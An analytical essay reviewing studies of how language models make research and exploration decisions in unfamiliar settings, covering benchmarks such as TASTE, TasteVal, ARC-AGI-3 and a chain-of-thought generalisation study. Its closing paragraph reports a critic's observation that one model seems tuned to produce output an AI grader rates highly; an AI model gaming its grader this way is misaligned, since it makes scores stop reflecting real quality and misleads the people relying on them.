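Choosing which research to do is also a decision about something new, but nobody can look up or compute the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models make such choices in AI safety. A model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were confident and likely to be shared. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

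Even 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Someone guessing at random would match at least 55 of the 92 choices about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by luck is higher. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With so few pairs, guessing could easily produce any score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But there is no sign that the large recent gains in mathematics have carried over to this test.

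TASTE measures agreement with experts, which is only a substitute for accuracy. Even a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The score also does not measure coherence.

Models make much better research decisions when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight new AI research problems. The model designed an experiment, a separate program ran it and reported the results, and the model used them to design the next. Each test ended after its experiments had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours had passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

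The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, beat that standard. Its score corresponds to reaching the experts' level with about 43% of the computation used for experiments, a multiplier of 2.3. The multiplier is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end puts the model ahead of the experts. Sherburn kept the problems private to keep them out of training data.

TASTE and TasteVal differ in scope as well as feedback. One tests judgments about the value of whole proposals, while the other fixes the problem and tests only judgments about how to make progress on it. Other evidence suggests that this difference matters too. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Textbooks explain the standards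 for good study design at length, but there is no comparable manual for choosing a question.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide. They gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the later work, but matched its concrete approaches far less closely. This measure penalizes originality, since an excellent idea that no human group pursued in 2026 would score badly.

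### Written reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles

Writing out steps does not by itself make a network general, although the models that solved open problems did reason at length. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Their main network, which had only four layers, learned to apply two operations to strings of letters. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and the second shifts the letters along the string, moving those at the end to the front. If asked to apply the first operation to LAMP and then the second with a shift of one place, the network should write YNZC and then CYNZ.

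The network was perfect on the sequences of operations it had trained on. When familiar operations appeared in a new sequence, it got the whole answer right only 0.01% of the time, and it never succeeded with an unfamiliar operation. It also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training.

It reached some correct answers through incorrect steps. Shifting LAMP first gives PLAM, and replacing the letters then gives CYNZ, the same result as before. A network asked to shift first can therefore write YNZC, the wrong intermediate step, and still finish with the right answer. The final answer alone would not show that the network had followed the sequence it learned in training instead of the one it was given.

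Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from training and breaks down outside them. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, objected that each of their puzzles has one fixed sequence of steps, so solving it doesn't require trying an approach, noticing that it has failed and trying another, as large reasoning models can. He also doubted that the tiny networks in the study could reveal much about large ones, and pointed out that people's reasoning is often unreliable on unfamiliar problems too.

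The objection about size has held up well. Large models have since produced long, original proofs, and in the invented protein worlds they calculated exact probabilities that they could not have memorized. But the experiment still shows that a network trained to show its steps does not always learn a general method. The narrow range of training tasks probably matters as much as the networks' size. Kirsch and colleagues' digit classifiers also failed on new tasks until they had trained on thousands of others. Zhao and colleagues found that a very small amount of further training on a new sequence fixed the failure, so the networks had enough capacity to handle the sequence but hadn't learned the general rule.

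A more informative version would use thousands of letter operations and withhold some of them from training. Researchers could then give each network a program that checks its steps, and see whether the network recovers from its mistakes or repeats them.

### Learning a new environment by acting

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can gather its own evidence. The networks that learned two-armed bandits did this in a very simple form. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), extended the approach to a simulated three-dimensional world with an enormous number of possible tasks. The tasks differed in layouts, goals, objects and hidden rules about what happened when objects touched.

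In tests, the agent attempted each task several times with its weights fixed, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. In training, it received reward for all its attempts at a task, which made early exploration worthwhile.

Suppose that only one of four combinations of objects produces a reward, and the agent has six attempts. An agent without memory that chooses at random succeeds 1.5 times on average. An agent that never repeats a failed combination and sticks with the right one succeeds 6, 5, 4 or 3 times, depending on how soon it finds the right one, for an average of 4.5. Training on millions of such tasks, each with different hidden rules, favours this general strategy because no single combination is right in all of them.

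On held-out, hand-designed tasks, the Adaptive Agent improved over about as many attempts as human players did. This was a major advance on earlier agents, but every test took place in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. The tests therefore showed that an agent can learn to explore new examples of a familiar type of environment, but not how it would perform in a different type.

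In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to make training less specific by randomly generating abstract environments, each consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads and what reward it brings. With enough of these environments, a network learned to handle kinds of tasks that were not in its training. It needed more experience to adapt to each task, as is natural for any learner with a broader prior.

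Large language models can also learn from rewards without this kind of training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score for each attempt at a task, then showed it all its earlier attempts and scores before it tried again. Its answers improved in an arithmetic puzzle, creative writing and a simulated science laboratory, and it did better than with methods that asked it to criticize its own work in words. In some experiments the model scored its own attempts and still improved, so an outside judge is helpful but not always necessary.

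One of the best-known current tests of learning by acting is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, says that the model was the first to score 100%. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

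The low number of actions is especially informative because a system could eventually beat many games by trying everything, but can only beat them quickly if it draws good conclusions from little evidence. But developers can practise on public games or generate similar ones, so efficiency on hidden games would be better evidence. The result also measures whether the system succeeds rather than whether its choices are coherent.

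### Feedback or familiarity?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on games with unknown rules but below chance on TASTE. The research proposals in TASTE are surely closer to its training text than the games are, since millions of papers, reviews and discussions cover what makes research worthwhile, whereas each game has its own rules. If similarity to training were the main influence on success, the model should have done better on TASTE than on the games. The two tests also differ in feedback, because the model sees a response to every action in the games but never learns whether its choices in TASTE were right.

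TasteVal suggests the same, since the models it tested made good research decisions when each experiment returned a result. Learned optimizers also worked on networks far larger than those they were trained on, partly because the new task supplied a gradient at every step.

But familiarity still matters when a model gets feedback. The language models trained on text from before 1931 had 100 attempts at each Python problem, and their only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. Testing programs for correctness is little help if the model never writes a correct one. The same limit presumably explains many of the failures of OpenAI's model on open problems, because proofs of those problems would have been just as easy to check as the proofs it found. Hall and Myers's result is evidence that familiarity can help without feedback, since models designed good studies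 without seeing any results, in an area where the training text contains plenty of explicit advice.

Feedback is also hard to separate from familiarity, because developers can use a checker during training. If a program can score answers to mathematical problems, a model can practise on millions of problems and learn general habits of reasoning. Baig and colleagues point out that many questions in AI safety offer no such automatic reward. Models may therefore be bad at TASTE partly because they have had little practice at such judgements, even though they have read a great deal about research.

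The unit distance result suggests that practice matters a great deal. OpenAI says that it did not build the model into a system for searching through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked the proof only after the model had written it, so their approval could not have guided its reasoning. But the model can apply the rules of mathematics itself, which lets it catch a false step and try something else. On this interpretation, training stored a procedure for checking as well as one for guessing, and the model used its computation to alternate between them. A research proposal contains far fewer claims that a model can test by reasoning alone.

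Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models to choose between pairs of research proposals from both well-known and obscure areas. For half the pairs in each area, the model could run a small pilot experiment before choosing. If feedback matters most, the pilots should help about as much in obscure areas as in well-known ones. If familiarity matters most, the models should do badly in obscure areas even with pilots, because they would not know which experiments to run or how to interpret them. Researchers would have to judge the choices by how the full projects turned out, since experts might share the models' mistakes.

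The feedback also has to measure the right thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it seems very good at producing output an AI grader will rate highly. A model that has learned to satisfy a grader will carry that habit into new situations, including those where a high score no longer indicates a good decision.
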